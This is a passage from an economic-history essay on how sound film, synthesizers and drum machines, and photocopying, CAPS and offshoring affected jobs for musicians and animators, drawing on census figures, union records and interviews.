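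The federal census of manufactures, which treated film studios as factories, recorded no general growth in studio work after 1929 either. Studios employed an average of 10,784 wage earners in 1929 and 10,777 in 1933. Over those years their total wages fell by 26 per cent, through lower rates, more part-time work or both, and the number of salaried employees also fell. The work was irregular too, with 7,880 wage earners in May 1933 and 13,734 in September. Sound was well established by 1929 and the Depression followed, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of sound on studio employment. But they show that studios did not have many new jobs to offer when most of the cinema musicians were looking for work.

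### What became of the musicians?

The Bureau found that the additional projectionists had not been musicians. The musicians' and projectionists' unions had promised to support each other in strikes, but they had no arrangement for moving musicians into projection jobs. In Washington, the projectionists' union had no permanently unemployed members, and 38 projectionists had a second regular job, 18 of them with the government.

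The Bureau's investigator traced 101 white musicians who had lost cinema jobs in October 1930. Their situation about a year later was as follows.

| Situation | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| No work, but support from family | 13 |
| No work and no support | 9 |
| Had left Washington | 20 |
| Unknown | 8 |

Of the 73 former cinema musicians traced in the city, 11 (15 per cent) had full-time work in music and 30 per cent had no work at all. Even the figure of 11 may overstate how many musicians the city's music business could absorb, because they played mostly in hotels and restaurants, where some orchestras had dismissed their own players to make room for musicians from the cinemas. The Bureau counted only the cinema musicians as casualties of technology, so the table leaves out the players they replaced.

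The investigator visited about 50 of the musicians at home. A widow with two children, who had earned $42.50 a week as an organist, took a job in a department store at $16 and later reached about $25 in a clothing shop. Another organist became chief usher in the cinema where he had played, at $10 a week plus $15 for handling its advertising. A few people were better off. One had been studying law while he played and was working as a lawyer within a week. Another had a sideline in advertising, which his wife said had improved by more than half since he stopped playing. Only two or three households were in real need, but most of the musicians disliked their new situation and wanted to return to music. A 53-year-old who had played in grand opera in Germany feared that his age would count against him.

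They faced a crowded market. The Washington branch of the union had 443 members who relied on music as their main income, and only 210 had any musical work, permanent or temporary. One of the city's radio stations had increased its spending on local musicians from $8,133 in the whole of 1930 to $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But in April 1931 it spread the money over 81 players, who earned about $16 a week each. At cinema wages, the same money would have supported 16 people. Weber estimated that 500 to 600 musicians nationwide made a living from radio.

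Radio stations later replaced live players with recordings too, according to the historian James Kraft. Brooks (1997), in *Stage to Studio*, a review of Kraft's book, accepts this broader story but finds many errors in the chapters on the early record industry. Records had in fact coexisted comfortably with live music for two decades, because vaudeville and other live entertainment were still growing. Radio and sound film then abruptly changed musicians' prospects. Kraft thinks Weber made matters worse by treating resistance to new technology as futile, although the deepening Depression would have weakened any union's position.

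The population censuses of 1930 and 1940 are a poor way to follow musicians' work over a longer period. In 1930, census takers recorded people's usual occupation whether or not they had work, so they would still have recorded an organist whom a cinema had dismissed the month before as an organist. In 1940, they asked what people were doing in a particular week. Both censuses also put players and music teachers in the same category. Several of the Washington musicians were giving lessons for much less than they had earned in a cinema, and the census could have counted them as musicians both times. A fairly stable total would therefore not mean that players had kept their livelihoods.

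### More parts for actors, and shorter careers

Sound also changed what film actors had to do, but the common belief that it ended most silent stars' careers is a myth, according to *The Birth of the Talkies*. Joan Crawford, Ronald Colman and Gary Cooper became more popular in sound films, and Mary Pickford and Clara Bow made successful ones before they retired. The usual example of a career ended by sound is that of John Gilbert, a screen lover whose slight voice made a preview audience laugh in 1929. Acting careers are precarious even without a change in technology, so stories about individual stars cannot show whether sound ended an unusual number of them.

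*What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?* (Hanssen, 2020) compares the rate at which working actors' film careers ended in the silent era, the transition to sound and the sound era. An earlier version of the study describes data on nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940. Careers ended at a much higher rate during the transition, for minor actors as well as stars.

Actors kept dropping out of films at a high rate after the transition to sound. Hanssen found that the rate was 30 to 50 per cent lower in the silent era than during the transition, but only 10 per cent lower in the sound era. For example, if 20 of every 100 working actors dropped out in a year of the transition, 10 to 14 would have done so in a year of the silent era and 18 in a year of the sound era. If silent actors' voices had been the only problem, the rate should have fallen back once those who could not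 adapt had gone.

Yet Hanssen also found that feature films employed many more actors after the change to sound, partly because sound had increased demand for films. Each actor was more likely than before to disappear from the screen soon after getting a part. The two findings may be connected, since an industry that tries out more newcomers in small roles will also have more short careers. The Depression could also have raised the rate at which actors disappeared in the 1930s, so the jump during the transition is better evidence about sound than the high level that followed.

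Many of the newcomers came from the stage. Actors Equity, the theatre actors' union, counted 2,800 people whom studios had brought to Hollywood for sound films, most of them already union members. Broadway was in severe decline, so films gave work to some of the people whom the theatre could no longer support. Actors as a group fared better than musicians because studios still needed people to do much the same job, although they often hired different people to do it.

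Extras, the people who fill out crowd scenes, did worse. Early sound films had smaller casts and fewer crowds. Extras together earned $333,000 less in 1928 than in 1927, according to Central Casting, the agency through which producers hired them. In 1930 the agency had 17,541 people registered and work for about 800 a day, at $9.13 each. This is consistent with Hanssen's finding, which concerns actors with parts in feature films, but it means that more parts did not bring more work for all performers.

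### What people predicted in 1928 and 1929

The gloomiest forecast appeared in September 1928 in the Waipawa Mail's *Talking Films* (1928), a dispatch from London in a New Zealand newspaper. It said that sound films were likely to put two-thirds of British musicians out of work within two years, and that another 50,000 musicians would shortly lose their jobs in America. The American figure was never plausible. It was two and a half times the number of union members in all theatres, and the union had only about 60,000 professional members. It also conflicts with the dispatch's own estimate of the saving to American cinemas, which was a million pounds a year or more. A million pounds shared among 50,000 musicians is £20 each, less than two weeks' pay in an American cinema.

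Estimates of the job losses differed widely even at the time. In 1929 a musicians' organisation that wanted to march through New York claimed that 35,000 musicians were unemployed, while the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) put the figure at 3,000.

Weber was much too optimistic at first. By August 1928, the AFM had renegotiated half its contracts with theatres and lost only about 350 jobs, and he said the effect was smaller than expected. He later told members to expect the industry to "adjust itself back to the human element" in about a year, according to *The Birth of the Talkies*. But the contracts had only postponed the losses, as they did in Washington. In his 1931 report, Weber blamed the indiscriminate use of machines for the Depression.

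In April 1929 the *New York Times* mistakenly argued that musicians had every reason for optimism, because film companies were spending over $20 million on sound studios. It pointed out that a silent studio had employed two to four musicians to play during filming, while a sound studio kept two or more orchestras. This was good evidence that studio work would grow quickly, but it started from almost nothing and would still employ few musicians compared with theatres. Ten studios with two orchestras of 40 players each would have employed 800 people, while about 20,000 worked in theatres.

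Edward W. Smith of the Los Angeles musicians' union made a more accurate forecast, that sound films would eventually be a boon to musicians, but he was speaking for the one city where studios were hiring orchestras. Frank Gillmore, who ran Actors Equity, expected in 1928 that some beautiful silent actors would fail because they lacked a "screen voice", and Hanssen's results suggest that an unusual number of film careers did end. Gillmore and the head of the stagehands' union also announced that sound had caused no unemployment among their members, but by 1931 stagehands and the last vaudeville acts were losing their jobs.

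The pessimistic forecasters were therefore right about who would lose work, but they greatly overestimated the losses in the first few years, at least in America. The optimists correctly predicted new work in studios and on the radio, but they assumed there would be enough of it for the people cinemas were dismissing. None of the forecasters seems to have allowed for the delay between installing the equipment and dismissing the musicians, which made the early losses deceptively small.

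British records are too poor to judge the prediction that two-thirds of musicians would lose their work. Cinemas had created more than 3,000 orchestras by 1928. *When Squawkies Became Talkies*, a study based largely on Musicians' Union records, finds that cinema owners were eager to dismiss these orchestras as soon as they could, and that the dismissals added to the unemployment the Depression was already causing among entertainers. In June 1931, 4,478 people were registered at employment exchanges as musicians wholly without work, according to Hansard (1931), the record of parliamentary debates. If the orchestras had even five players each, that is well below the losses the forecast implied, but the count leaves out anyone who had found a few hours' playing, changed trades or never registered. When a member of Parliament asked how many of the 4,478 had lost their work because of sound films,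 Margaret Bondfield, the Minister of Labour, replied that she had no information and doubted that she could find an earlier figure for comparison.

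## Did synthesizers and drum machines replace session musicians?

Sound film and the record industry created a small number of very good jobs for session musicians, players hired for individual recordings or performances of other people's music. *The History of Horn Playing in Los Angeles from 1920 to 1970* (Hilliard, 1999) reports that those in Los Angeles film studios often earned more than any symphony player. In *For the Record* (Burlingame, 1997), a history of session musicians, the percussionist Phil Kraus recalls that only 200 or 300 people in New York did recording work in the boom years before synthesizers. From the 1960s, manufacturers brought out a series of instruments that could imitate these players.

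### What each machine did

The Mellotron, a keyboard from the 1960s, imitated a string section by playing recordings of one. Each key played a strip of tape that held a few seconds of violins playing that note. The string synthesizers of the 1970s instead generated a tone electronically and mixed it with slightly mistuned copies, which sounds a little like a dozen violinists who are never perfectly together.

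Early drum machines offered a few fixed rhythms. By about 1980, users could choose which drum sounded at each step of a bar, and the machine would repeat the pattern in perfect time. The Roland TR-808 made its sounds with electronic circuits, while the Linn LM-1 played short digital recordings of real drums, called samples. Its inventor says in Reverb's *Roger Linn on Drum Samples, Prince, and Unlocking Virtuosity in Electronic Music* that his friend Art Wood played all the original samples. Wood's drumming could therefore appear on many records made without hiring a drummer.

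Sampling keyboards such as the Fairlight CMI let a user record any sound, for example one trumpet note, and play it back at different pitches. Samplers are a reproduction technology because they reuse pieces of a performance, as a record reuses a whole one, and also a production tool because the pieces are small enough to make new music from.

MIDI, a standard for connecting electronic instruments, followed in 1983. It carries instructions for which note to play, when, and how hard, rather than the sound itself. A computer can store these instructions for every part in a piece and send each part to a different machine. Stereophile's *Music Danger*, from the end of the 1980s, describes a composer assigning the parts, setting when each one enters and how loud it is, and then pressing a key or two to record the whole composition.

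Prices fell quickly. According to Lavengood (2022) in *The Yamaha DX7 in Synthesizer History*, the Fairlight cost tens of thousands of dollars in 1979, so only successful artists could afford one. The first LM-1s sold for about $5,000, according to The Vinyl Factory, and the LinnDrum of 1982 cost roughly half as much. In 1986 the Kurzweil 250, a studio keyboard with 135 sounds, cost nearly $20,000, but its maker had just announced a home model at $6,000 to $8,000 (Franckling, 1986, *Synthesizer society*). By then American synthesizer sales had risen sixfold in five years and overtaken sales of acoustic pianos.

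Even the expensive machines were cheap compared with players. The union rate for recording commercials in 1982 was $64.40 an hour for each musician, so an LM-1 cost as much as 78 hours of drumming. At the same rate, a producer who replaced twelve violinists with one keyboard player and a $20,000 Kurzweil would recover its price in 28 hours of recording. (This leaves out programming time, which raises the machine's cost, and pension and repeat payments, which raise the players'.)

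### Records and commercials

Drummers were the most exposed to replacement, because keeping a steady beat is the most mechanical job in a band. The Los Angeles Times' *Beat at their own game* (2003) describes what happened to some of the best. Hal Blaine, who had played on 42 number-one songs, said he would be homeless without his pension. Rick Marotta, who had once turned work away, said he could no longer make a living from sessions alone. Jim Keltner was still in great demand, but that had become unusual.

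The article also reports that more than 30,000 musicians were contracted for sound recordings through Local 47, the Los Angeles branch of the AFM, in about 1998. By 2002 the number had fallen by over a fifth, to 23,500. Local 47 had fewer than 9,000 members, so these figures must be for engagements, counting the same people many times. They also start almost twenty years after the LM-1 came out, when record companies were cutting back and people had begun to make albums on laptops. The article's only evidence about the 1980s, when drum machines spread, is the players' memories.

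Session drummers also lost work because more groups played on their own records after the Beatles. Public taste changed too. The producer Rick Rubin argued that hip-hop had taught listeners to prefer the perfectly regular beat of a machine. At the time, he was recording the rapper Jay-Z with an old TR-808, although he could easily have afforded a drummer. If Rubin is right, drummers could not have kept this work by charging less, because the machines displaced them more through the sound they made popular than through the money they saved.

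Disco is a weaker explanation for the loss of session work. DJs replaced bands in nightclubs, which helps explain why dance bands lost work in the 1970s. But musicians still had to play on the records, and many disco records used large string sections.

Franckling wrote in 1986 that advertising agencies no longer had to hire full bands for jingles. But session players had also begun to face competition from musicians working for less. In July 1982 the AFM signed a contract with Tuesday Productions, a San Diego jingle company that had been using non-union players. It allowed the company to pay $40 an hour instead of $64.40, with no residuals, the payments musicians receive when a recording is reused. Dennis Dreith, who worked for a competitor in Los Angeles, told Burlingame that the deal cost his company huge sums overnight. The contract ran until March 1986, so it covered almost exactly the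 years in which the LinnDrum and MIDI came into use. Advertisers later began licensing existing pop songs, which also left less work for jingle players. Without a count of jingle sessions, nobody can say how much each of these changes mattered.

### Film and television scores

Television orchestras shrank a few players at a time. In *Ensemble Blues* (Burlingame 1995), the composer Dennis McCarthy explains how package deals encouraged this. Under a package deal, a producer pays the composer a single fee for a finished recording, and the composer keeps whatever he doesn't spend on players. As budgets fell, a composer might cut twelve violins to six and fill out the sound with a synthesizer. Then a rival would offer to do the job for $1,000 less, and soon the six violins would be down to two, plus the synthesizer.

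By 1995 only a handful of weekly series still used mainly acoustic players, though McCarthy conducted more than 40 every week for *Star Trek*. Mark Snow, who had scored *Hart to Hart* with an orchestra around 1980, was making the music for *The X-Files* in his home studio. Jan Hammer had already written and performed the music for 44 episodes of *Miami Vice* by himself.

Soloists fared better than section players. Snow said producers of television films usually wanted synthesizers with three to five live soloists, because one expressive saxophone or flute hid the synthesizers' mechanical quality. This fits Imas's model, in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, because a good soloist improves the whole score. Adding a twelfth violin to a section of eleven makes a difference that few listeners notice.

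The best earnings figures come from the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy (LAANE), a campaigning research group, which found that session wages in Los Angeles fell from $50 million to $15.5 million in fifteen years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who gets left out of all those Hollywood tax incentives?* (2014). The AFM, which was then campaigning for tax credits to keep scoring in America, paid for the research, according to Jazzline's *Los Angeles Musicians Earnings Fall*. LAANE estimated that Los Angeles had 94 per cent of unionised recording work in North America, so the lost wages had not simply gone to union players in New York or Nashville.

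LAANE mainly blamed studios for recording scores abroad. The music for *Draft Day*, for example, was played in Macedonia while its composer directed the session remotely from Los Angeles. This loss differs from the one McCarthy described, because the studio was still paying an orchestra. The newspaper also cites synthesizers, package deals and a fashion for pop songs in place of composed scores, but it does not estimate how much of the $34.5 million was due to each cause.

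The timing does not settle the question either. Local 47's members earned $30 million from film and television in 2007 and about $15 million in 2014, according to ArtsJournal's *Offshoring Hollywood Musicians* (2014). Television composers had adopted synthesizers long before this fall, which points towards offshoring as the cause. But sampled orchestras were also becoming much more convincing in those years, and offshoring was not new. By 1955, four-fifths of filmed television shows used music recorded overseas, mostly to avoid a union levy.

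Musicians' earnings can also fall when they play as much as before. The Los Angeles Times' *How the rise of streaming could turn Hollywood musicians into an endangered species* explains that residuals sometimes came to twice the original session pay, but musicians received none for programmes made for streaming services. The union estimated that this could eventually cost them 50 to 75 per cent of their income. Most of that loss would come after LAANE's figures end, but it would distort any attempt to extend them to the present.

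About 5,000 Los Angeles musicians who worked in film and television scoring went on strike in 1980. In January 2024, about 3,000 AFM members worked under the film and television contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meet the veteran L.A. violinist fighting on behalf of Hollywood musicians*. That suggests a fall of 40 per cent, though the two figures may not cover the same group.

Cheaper scores could never have lowered film prices enough to create much new work. A $100 million production might spend less than $400,000 on musicians' pay. If the studio replaced all of them and passed on the whole saving, the price of the film would fall by less than 0.4 per cent. Even with a price elasticity of demand of 2, ticket sales would rise by less than 1 per cent. Film musicians could still gain if production grew for other reasons.

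### Theatre pits and touring bands

In theatres, a synthesizer's effect on jobs depended on what the producer would have done without it. The producers of the Broadway musical *Grand Hotel* replaced eight string players with one synthesizer player to save money, a net loss of seven jobs. But the Los Angeles Times' *Strike Out the Band?*, which reported the dispute in 1991, also described dance companies that had replaced taped music with a synthesizer player. Small theatres put on musicals they could not have afforded with a band, and some touring shows stayed in business by doing without the usual 28-piece house orchestra.

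Brett Sommer, a New Jersey musician, hoped to sell schools a system that would let one trained keyboard player provide a full score. He said schools bought 90 per cent of American licences for musicals and many had no orchestra. He had a product to promote, but his argument is sound for schools that would otherwise use a tape, because the system would not replace an orchestra there. The article has no figures on how many theatres were replacing an orchestra and how many had never had one.

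Some newer shows also need electronic instruments for their sound. *Synthesizers, Virtual Orchestras, and Ableton Live* (2019), a study of Broadway, points out that orchestrators cannot convincingly reproduce hip hop without digital technology. It also finds that producers often press for smaller orchestras as other costs rise. A show may therefore use a keyboard for its sound, to save money, or for both reasons.

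The evidence about touring bands is anecdotal. Barry Manilow toured Britain in January 1982 with synthesizers in place of several orchestral players. This so alarmed the British Musicians' Union that one of its branches voted to ban synthesizers. On one of Madonna's tours in the mid-1980s, two players operated the equivalent of 26 sound machines and could bring in recorded backing vocals by pressing a single key. Neither case shows how many musicians touring bands employed in total, and pop tours were becoming more numerous and lavish.

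### What the long-run counts can show

The American census counted musicians and composers at the right times to test whether synthesizers and drum machines had a large national effect on their numbers. The figures below come from the National Endowment for the Arts' *Artists Increase 54% in the 1980s* (1993).

| Year | Musicians and composers | Share of labour force |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 99,533 | 0.125% |
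| 1980 | 140,556 | 0.136% |
| 1990 | 148,020 | 0.121% |

The number of musicians grew by only 5 per cent in the 1980s, down from 41 per cent in the 1970s, while the number of artists of all kinds grew by 54 per cent. If musicians had kept their 1980 share of the labour force, there would have been about 18,500 more of them in 1990. The timing of the slowdown fits the idea that synthesizers were displacing players, but it could also be explained by clubs continuing to replace bands with DJs, or by exceptional growth in the 1970s.

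The census is also too coarse to show what happened in the studios. If all 300 of New York's recording musicians had given up music in 1980, the national count would have fallen by only 0.2 per cent. As in 1930, the census could also count an unemployed drummer as a musician.

Union membership fell far more, from over 300,000 in the mid-1970s to about 70,000 today, but it is a poor measure of how much work musicians had. In the mid-1970s the AFM had more than twice as many members as the census counted musicians, partly because it included Canadians and many people who played only occasionally. In *The Viability of the American Federation of Musicians in the 21st Century*, Weissman (2019) gives several reasons for the decline that have little to do with synthesizers. Courts ruled that nightclub musicians were independent contractors, which weakened the union's hold on clubs. Popular music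 moved from orchestras of fifteen or twenty to groups of three to five, which are harder to organise. Later, musicians who booked their own shows and released their own recordings saw little reason to pay dues.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers* counts 169,800 jobs in 2024. This figure is not directly comparable with those in the table because it counts jobs instead of people and leaves out composers. Taken at face value, it would mean growth of 15 per cent since 1990, while the American labour force grew by about a third. Most of the jobs also differ from studio work: 47 per cent are self-employment, and 35 per cent are with churches, civic groups and similar organisations.

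Counts of main jobs also miss a good deal of playing. Music was the most popular field for a second job in 1995, according to New Music USA's *NEA releases landmark study on multiple jobholding in the arts*. The census table would no longer include a violinist who lost her studio work and became a teacher who plays at weekends, and it would never have included a teacher who bought a synthesizer and began playing at weddings.

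None of these figures isolates the effect of the machines the way Koenig's study isolated the effect of television. A similar test might compare session drummers with oboists in the early 1980s, since the LM-1 could replace drummers but not oboists. It would require union records of who played on which sessions. Local 47's archives were closed when Hilliard was writing in 1999, so he had to rely on interviews.

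### Who got the new work?

Some musicians threatened by the machines learned to operate them. Jimmy Bralower was a New York session drummer when somebody brought a TR-808 into the studio and he found that it could play rhythms he could not. He became the city's leading drum programmer and worked on Peter Gabriel's *So*. Some producers asked to leave his name off the credits because they were embarrassed to have used a machine. He later became a vice president of Atlantic Records. Marotta became a composer for television comedies. The composer Patrick Williams feared around 1990 that he would have to leave the business, then taught himself the technology and began to enjoy his work again.

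Journalists could find these players because they were still in music. Marotta mentioned a well-known colleague from the 1970s who was working at a car dealership, and Keltner remembered a drummer who gave up on Los Angeles and went home to Tulsa, although Keltner had advised him to buy a drum machine. The interviews show that session players could make the change, but not how many did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' study of Washington's cinema musicians in 1931 traced nearly all of them, and it gave a much bleaker picture than interviews with the most successful would have.

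It is also unclear whether the new work paid as well. Marotta found television composing steadier than sessions, though less satisfying. A home-studio composer could keep money that would once have gone to an orchestra, but McCarthy's account suggests that competition soon passed much of the saving to producers. The composer also had to do the work of a performer and an engineer for the same fee. Official pay figures are little help because they leave out the self-employed, including most people with home studios.

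Players also found work making the samples. Orchestras record libraries of notes that composers use to imitate an orchestra, and members of the BBC Symphony Orchestra receive a share of the profits from one such library, according to Far Out's *Why did the Musicians Union outlaw synthesisers in 1982?*. These players are few compared with the number their recordings could replace, as were the studio orchestras that recorded scores for thousands of cinemas. A profit share at least pays them for later use, which a session fee alone would not.

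Recording itself expanded. The owner of a studio referral service estimated that Los Angeles had 15 professional studios in 1969, 50 to 60 in 1979 and 125 to 175 in 1988, when the Los Angeles Times interviewed him for *Record Studios Face the Music*. By then the city also had several hundred smaller studios, and musicians had hundreds more in their homes. One studio manager thought more recording was going on than ever. This meant work for engineers and producers, but not necessarily for session players. Wally Heider, a retired studio owner, complained that five people with keyboards and perhaps a drummer now did the work of a 60-piece film orchestra.

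### Shrinking, reshaping and expanding

The evidence that machines reduced session work is strongest for television scoring, where composers described replacing particular players with synthesizers and explained why it was profitable. Machines plausibly also reduced work for drummers and jingle players, but the evidence is mostly those players' recollections. Offshoring probably explains much of the later fall in Los Angeles musicians' earnings, though the evidence is too limited to estimate what percentage was due to offshoring or to machines.

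The record rules out a collapse among musicians as a whole on the scale that cinema players suffered after 1928. The number of musicians was still rising in 1990, although the 5 per cent growth of the 1980s could hide heavy losses among a few thousand specialists. The clearest growth was in the number of people who could make a recording, many of whom did so for pleasure. In 1988 an official at Berklee College of Music in Boston told The Christian Science Monitor (*Machines behind the music*) that he saw "a burgeoning amateur experience and a shrinking professional experience". The studio musicians' losses and the growth of home recording fit his description, though the census suggests that the profession as a whole was growing slowly rather than shrinking.

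## What did photocopying, offshoring and computers do to animators' jobs?

Hand-drawn animation took far more routine work than a recording session. An 80-minute film has about 115,000 frames, and many frames combine several drawings. *Sleeping Beauty* (1959) needed nearly a million drawings, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How ‘One Hundred and One Dalmatians’ Saved Disney*.

Animators first sketched a character's movements in pencil. Clean-up artists redrew the sketches so that every line and jacket button matched from one drawing to the next. Inkers traced each drawing onto the front of a transparent sheet, called a cel, and painters filled in the colours on the back. Finally, a camera crew laid the cels over a painted background and photographed them frame by frame.

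Xerography, a photocopying process, printed animators' drawings straight onto cels. Later, Disney's Computer Animation Production System (CAPS) let artists colour and combine scanned drawings on a screen. Computer animation then did away with the drawings.

| Step | Photocopier (about 1960) | CAPS (about 1990) | Computer animation (features from 1995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animating | Pencil | Pencil | Animators pose digital models |
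| Clean-up | Pencil | Pencil | Not needed |
| Inking | Machine copies the lines | Artists colour scanned lines | Not needed |
| Painting | By hand | Artists fill in colours on screen | Artists design surfaces |
| Backgrounds | By hand | By hand, then scanned | Artists build and light digital sets |
| Photography | Camera crew | Software combines the layers | Software computes each picture |

Computer animation also created jobs, described in *From Pencils to Pixels*, an article on the trade site AWN. Modellers build each character in three dimensions. Riggers then add controls, a little like a puppet's strings, that let an animator bend the character's elbow or raise its eyebrow. Lighting artists decide where the light in a scene comes from. Finally, computers render the scene by working out what the camera would see.

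### The end of hand inking

Inking at Disney was slow, skilled work. *In Her Own Words* (Korkis, 2019) reproduces an interview with Phyllis Craig, who painted and inked there in the 1950s. She recalled that the two kings in *Sleeping Beauty* had about 16 colours of ink, and that a cel often took longer to ink than to paint. For characters like these, a machine that copied the lines could remove half or more of the labour between a clean pencil drawing and a finished cel. Disney tried the machine on short films, then used it for the whole of *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* (1961), whose spots would have been very laborious to trace by hand.

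Accounts of what happened to the inkers conflict. Craig said that Disney laid off all but two or three of them, then offered them places on the photocopying crew, which they regarded as production-line work. Those who had painted before could return to painting. The historian Mindy Johnson writes in *Once Upon a Dream* (Mindy Johnson Creative, 2018) that Disney laid off nobody, invited its best inkers to train on the copier, and found jobs at other studios for those who chose to leave. She names Joyce Carlson among the best inkers, but Carlson recalled in *In Her Own Words* (Cartoon Research) that "they showed me the door" and that she turned down a transfer to painting.

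Part of this disagreement may be about words. A woman who lost her job and refused a worse one could say that Disney laid her off, while the studio could say that she chose to leave. All three agree that hand inking almost ended. A reader commenting on the newsletter Animation Obsessive wrote that the number of inkers fell from about forty to two. That fits Craig's memory, but the reader gave no source.

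Some inkers would probably have lost their jobs even without the copier. *Sleeping Beauty* lost money, and Walt Disney cut his animation staff significantly after its release, according to the Walt Disney Family Museum's *The Making and Impact of One Hundred and One Dalmatians*. But the inkers were looking for work at a much better time than the cinema organists of 1930, because television needed more and more cartoons. Jim Hill Media, a Disney history site, reports that new studios were eager to hire Disney's artists. Carlson said that former Disney inkers and painters could always get work from outside firms.

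Cartoon Brew's *Disney's Quartet Of Remaining Ink And Paint Artists Preserve The Studio's Handcrafted* notes that almost all inkers and painters were women. Disney kept them apart from the young male animators, and colleagues jokingly called their department "The Nunnery". Craig said that most painters knew nothing about making cartoons beyond their own job. This must have made it harder for them to move into work that the copier did not threaten. Even so, Johnson names eleven women who helped animate *Sleeping Beauty* and says there were many more.

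### Two strikes over work sent abroad

The photocopier left painters and animators with plenty of work, but in television much of that work went to countries where labour was cheaper. The television studio Hanna-Barbera had provided half to three-quarters of all union animation jobs in Los Angeles for most of the 1960s and 1970s, according to an estimate Jeff Massie posted under the Animation Guild's *Animation Employment, Fall 2009* (2009). Its cartoons used limited animation, which saves labour by using fewer drawings. During the 1970s, it and other studios began to cut costs further by subcontracting the work abroad.

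In 1979 Local 839, the Los Angeles animators' union now called the Animation Guild, struck against the television studios and won a "runaway clause", which guaranteed work to local employees before a studio could send any outside Los Angeles County. The strike surprised the studios and lasted only two weeks, according to *Mouse in Transition*, a memoir by Hulett, a writer in Disney's story department who later became the union's business representative.

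In 1982 the studios wanted the clause removed and were ready for a strike. Hulett recalls that about 350 members came to the union meeting that authorised one, and that two-thirds voted in favour. The union then had between 1,000 and 1,600 active members, so at most about a quarter voted to strike. The union's president had wrongly told the meeting that there would be another vote before anybody walked out.

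Disney had sent no work abroad before 1979, but by 1982 it had started to, and it refused to accept the clause. During the strike, some artists at the television studios secretly drew storyboards at home for their employers. Disney gave out no work to do at home, so its strikers had no such income. After more than two months, lawyers told them that they could resign from the union and return to work without penalty. Ninety-six of them, about half, did so. The union's parent organisation ordered the local's leaders to end the strike and take whatever contract they could get.

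The animators lost the clause, and studios then sent virtually all television animating, inking and painting overseas, according to the Animation Guild's *The ’50s through the ’90s*. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that even Disney planned to have a Saturday-morning series finished in Korea and Japan. The local's membership fell to 800 in 1987. Hulett recalls in the Animation Guild's *We are 839 Digital Magazine* that it was just over 700 by the end of the decade, after Filmation closed. Filmation was the last television studio that did all its animation in the United States.

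Automation is a poor explanation for this collapse. Disney had been using photocopied cels for more than twenty years by then, and it didn't release its first feature coloured entirely by computer until three years after membership fell to 800. The studios also sent animating abroad along with inking and painting, and no machine of the 1980s could animate a Saturday-morning cartoon by itself.

Photocopying and offshoring both eliminated animation jobs in Los Angeles, but only photocopying reduced the total labour a cartoon needed, because nobody had to trace the drawings by hand. Offshoring moved the work to painters in places such as Seoul, who filled in the same cels for lower wages. Union membership in Los Angeles would fall in both cases, so its decline is not evidence that cartoons needed less work. If anything, cheaper foreign labour gave studios less reason to buy machines.

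### Disney buys computers and hires animators

Disney adopted computers just as its animation business was recovering. In 1986 it hired Pixar, then a small computer-graphics company, to help build a computer system called CAPS. *The Rescuers Down Under* (1990) was the first feature made entirely with it. Animators still drew on paper, and clean-up artists still redrew their work. Operators then scanned the drawings, and the ink-and-paint department coloured them on a screen. By 1994, Disney's artists painted cels by hand only for sale in galleries, according to a magazine report by Barbara Robertson, who toured the departments that year (reproduced in Ong, 1995, *Some info on Disney's CAPS system*).

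Carmen Sanderson, one of the painters Robertson met, had joined Disney straight from school in 1945 and was now colouring on a computer. Her case suggests painters could learn the new job quickly, although nobody seems to have published how many made the change. CAPS also required people to run the scanners and check the combined pictures for mistakes.

Disney used much of the time it saved to make more elaborate pictures. Before CAPS, the department could give coloured outlines only to the most important characters, but by 1994 some characters had outlines in 10 or 12 colours. Multiplane shots, which create depth by moving several layers of artwork at different speeds, went from three in *The Little Mermaid* (1989) to hundreds in *The Lion King* (1994). Films still cost about as much as before, according to a CAPS team member cited in Animation Obsessive's *When Disney Went Digital*.

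Disney's animation staff grew from 125 in 1985 to 1,500 in 1995, by the guild's count. Disney released a feature every two or three years in the early 1980s and about one a year by the mid-1990s. If output doubled or tripled while the staff grew twelvefold, labour per film rose to between four and six times its old level. This overstates the change, because many of the staff in 1995 were preparing films for later years and Disney had been at a low point in 1985. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with a large fall in labour per film.

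CAPS did not make films cheaper, so the boom was not an example of the Jevons paradox. Studios hired animators because *The Lion King* earned more than $1 billion in profit, much of it from videos and toys, and they wanted another film like it. Warner Bros., Fox and others opened animation divisions, and American studios began to bring in foreign animators instead of sending work abroad. CAPS may have contributed to the boom by making films look better.

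The guild's membership roughly quadrupled between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, to nearly 2,900. A general boom in Hollywood explains only a small part of that growth. Employment in California's film and sound-recording industries rose only 23 per cent between 1990 and 1995, from 112,900 to 139,300, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees*.

The shortage of animators also raised their pay. Experienced animators went from $1,500 a week to nearly $3,000, and some earned $5,000, according to the union's president in the Los Angeles Times article *Disney Plans Big Cuts in Feature Animation*.

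### Disney gives up the pencil

Pixar released *Toy Story*, the first computer-animated feature, in 1995. Disney's drawn-animation workforce kept growing for several years afterwards, so in 1998, for example, the new technology would have looked harmless. The Disney headcounts below come from several sources.

| Year | Disney feature animation staff |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 125 |
| 1989 | 185 |
| 1995 | 1,400 to 1,500 |
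| 1999 | 2,200 |
| 2004 | 600 |
| 2016 | 570 |

Disney began the cuts in 2001 and gave money as the reason. Its recent hand-drawn films had cost more and sold fewer toys and videos, and executives asked everyone to take pay cuts of 30 to 50 per cent as their contracts expired. Disney also planned to cut jobs at its main studio in Burbank, according to the union's business representative.

| Occupation | Staff before | Planned cut |
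|---|---|---|
| Animators | 71 | 33 (46%) |
| Clean-up artists | 127 | More than 30 (at least 24%) |
| Layout artists | 41 | 23 (56%) |

Disney planned to keep a larger share of its clean-up artists than of its animators. If machines had been taking over tasks within drawn films, clean-up artists should have lost their jobs first, because clean-up was the most repetitive of these jobs. The pattern fits Disney's stated plan to make fewer drawn films at a time. It could also reflect the schedule, because clean-up artists work on a film after the animators and still had *Treasure Planet* to finish.

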